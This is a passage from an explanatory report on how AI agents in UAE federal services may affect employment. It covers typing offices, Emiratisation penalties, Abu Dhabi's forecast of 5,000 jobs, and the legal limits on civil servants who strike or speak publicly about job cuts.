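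The UAE also has private typing offices, which fill in government forms for a fee. Mira is due to start doing the same job in March 2027, so these offices could lose customers even if every federal employee stays. Many contractors and typing-office workers are probably foreigners. There is no clear evidence yet that either group has lost work to the federal agents, and Mira can't take any until its first services open.

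#### Moves to private companies

The government cannot transfer a federal employee to a private company unless the employee asks. But it can make such a move more attractive through Emiratisation, which pressures companies to employ citizens. From July 2026, a company that misses its target pays AED 10,000 a month for each post it should have filled with a citizen, Aletihad (2026) reported.

Private companies are employing more citizens. They employed 171,000 in December 2025, according to Gulf News' *UAE workforce jumps 12.4% in 2025 as new firms surge, MoHRE says*, and more than 190,000 by the middle of 2026, according to its *More than 190,000 Emiratis now employed by UAE private sector*. That rise of about 19,000 in roughly half a year is more than twice the number of federal vacancies. The government has also extended Nafis, its programme to support citizens in private jobs, until 2040.

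These figures don't show where the 19,000 came from. They could be graduates in their first jobs, people who had been out of work or former civil servants, and only the last group would reduce the federal workforce. The quality of the jobs also varies. A company that pays a citizen AED 8,000 a month to do nothing still spends AED 2,000 less than it would on the penalty, which helps explain why the labour ministry warns companies against "fake Emiratisation".

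Citizens who want to start a business may be able to take entrepreneurship leave, on conditions set by the Cabinet. This fits Al Gergawi's remark in May that AI would give people more time for entrepreneurship. Leave is less frightening than resignation because the employee still has a post to return to. But if her section has learned to manage with an AI agent while she is away, her manager may question whether the post is still needed.

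### Abu Dhabi's forecast of 5,000 jobs

Abu Dhabi's government expects its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 to create more than 5,000 jobs "supporting Emiratisation efforts", according to the Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government*. The strategy has a budget of AED 13 billion and aims to digitise and automate all government processes.

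If all 5,000 jobs were in the Abu Dhabi government, they would increase its workforce of more than 25,000 (Department of Government Enablement, 2025) by up to a fifth. But the announcement doesn't specify that the jobs are in government. Some could be at the technology companies that share in the AED 13 billion, and some could last only until the systems are built.

The forecast also appears to count only the jobs created. If the strategy produced 5,000 jobs for engineers and project managers and removed 3,000 clerical ones, the department could report that it had met its forecast. The clerks wouldn't necessarily be qualified for the new jobs. It is unclear how many of the 5,000 jobs existed by December 2026. To judge the result, one would need to know who the employers were, how many jobs went to citizens and how many other posts disappeared over the same three years.

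The forecast is of limited use to federal employees because it concerns another government. That government has had its own personnel law since January 2026 and has much more money to spend on software for each employee.

### Why it is hard to learn what staff think

Most accounts of how federal employees feel about the plan come from ministers, newspapers or companies that sell AI. The UAE has no independent trade unions that could survey civil servants or bargain over the introduction of agents, and the civil service law has no article on unions or strikes.

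FAHR's rules on absence make no exception for a protest, so they would apply to a strike. An employee who stays away for one day without permission loses that day's pay and another day's pay as a penalty. Her employer can end her employment if she is absent for ten working days in a row without an acceptable excuse.

Employees who speak publicly about job cuts take a risk. The UAE Government's law requires them to protect the reputation of the government and of their own entity, and to follow the terms for using social media. It also bans them from disclosing confidential information without written permission, even after they leave. A clerk who posted her ministry's internal plan to halve her section could break all three rules. One who wrote only that she was worried about her job might be safe, but she would need to be fairly sure what the rules allowed.

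The lack of public complaints is therefore weak evidence of how staff feel. They may be afraid to complain, but many may also be glad to be rid of routine files. An anonymous survey run from outside the employees' own ministries would help, particularly if it reported the answers of citizens and foreigners separately, since foreigners whose right to live in the country depends on their contracts have more to lose by answering honestly.
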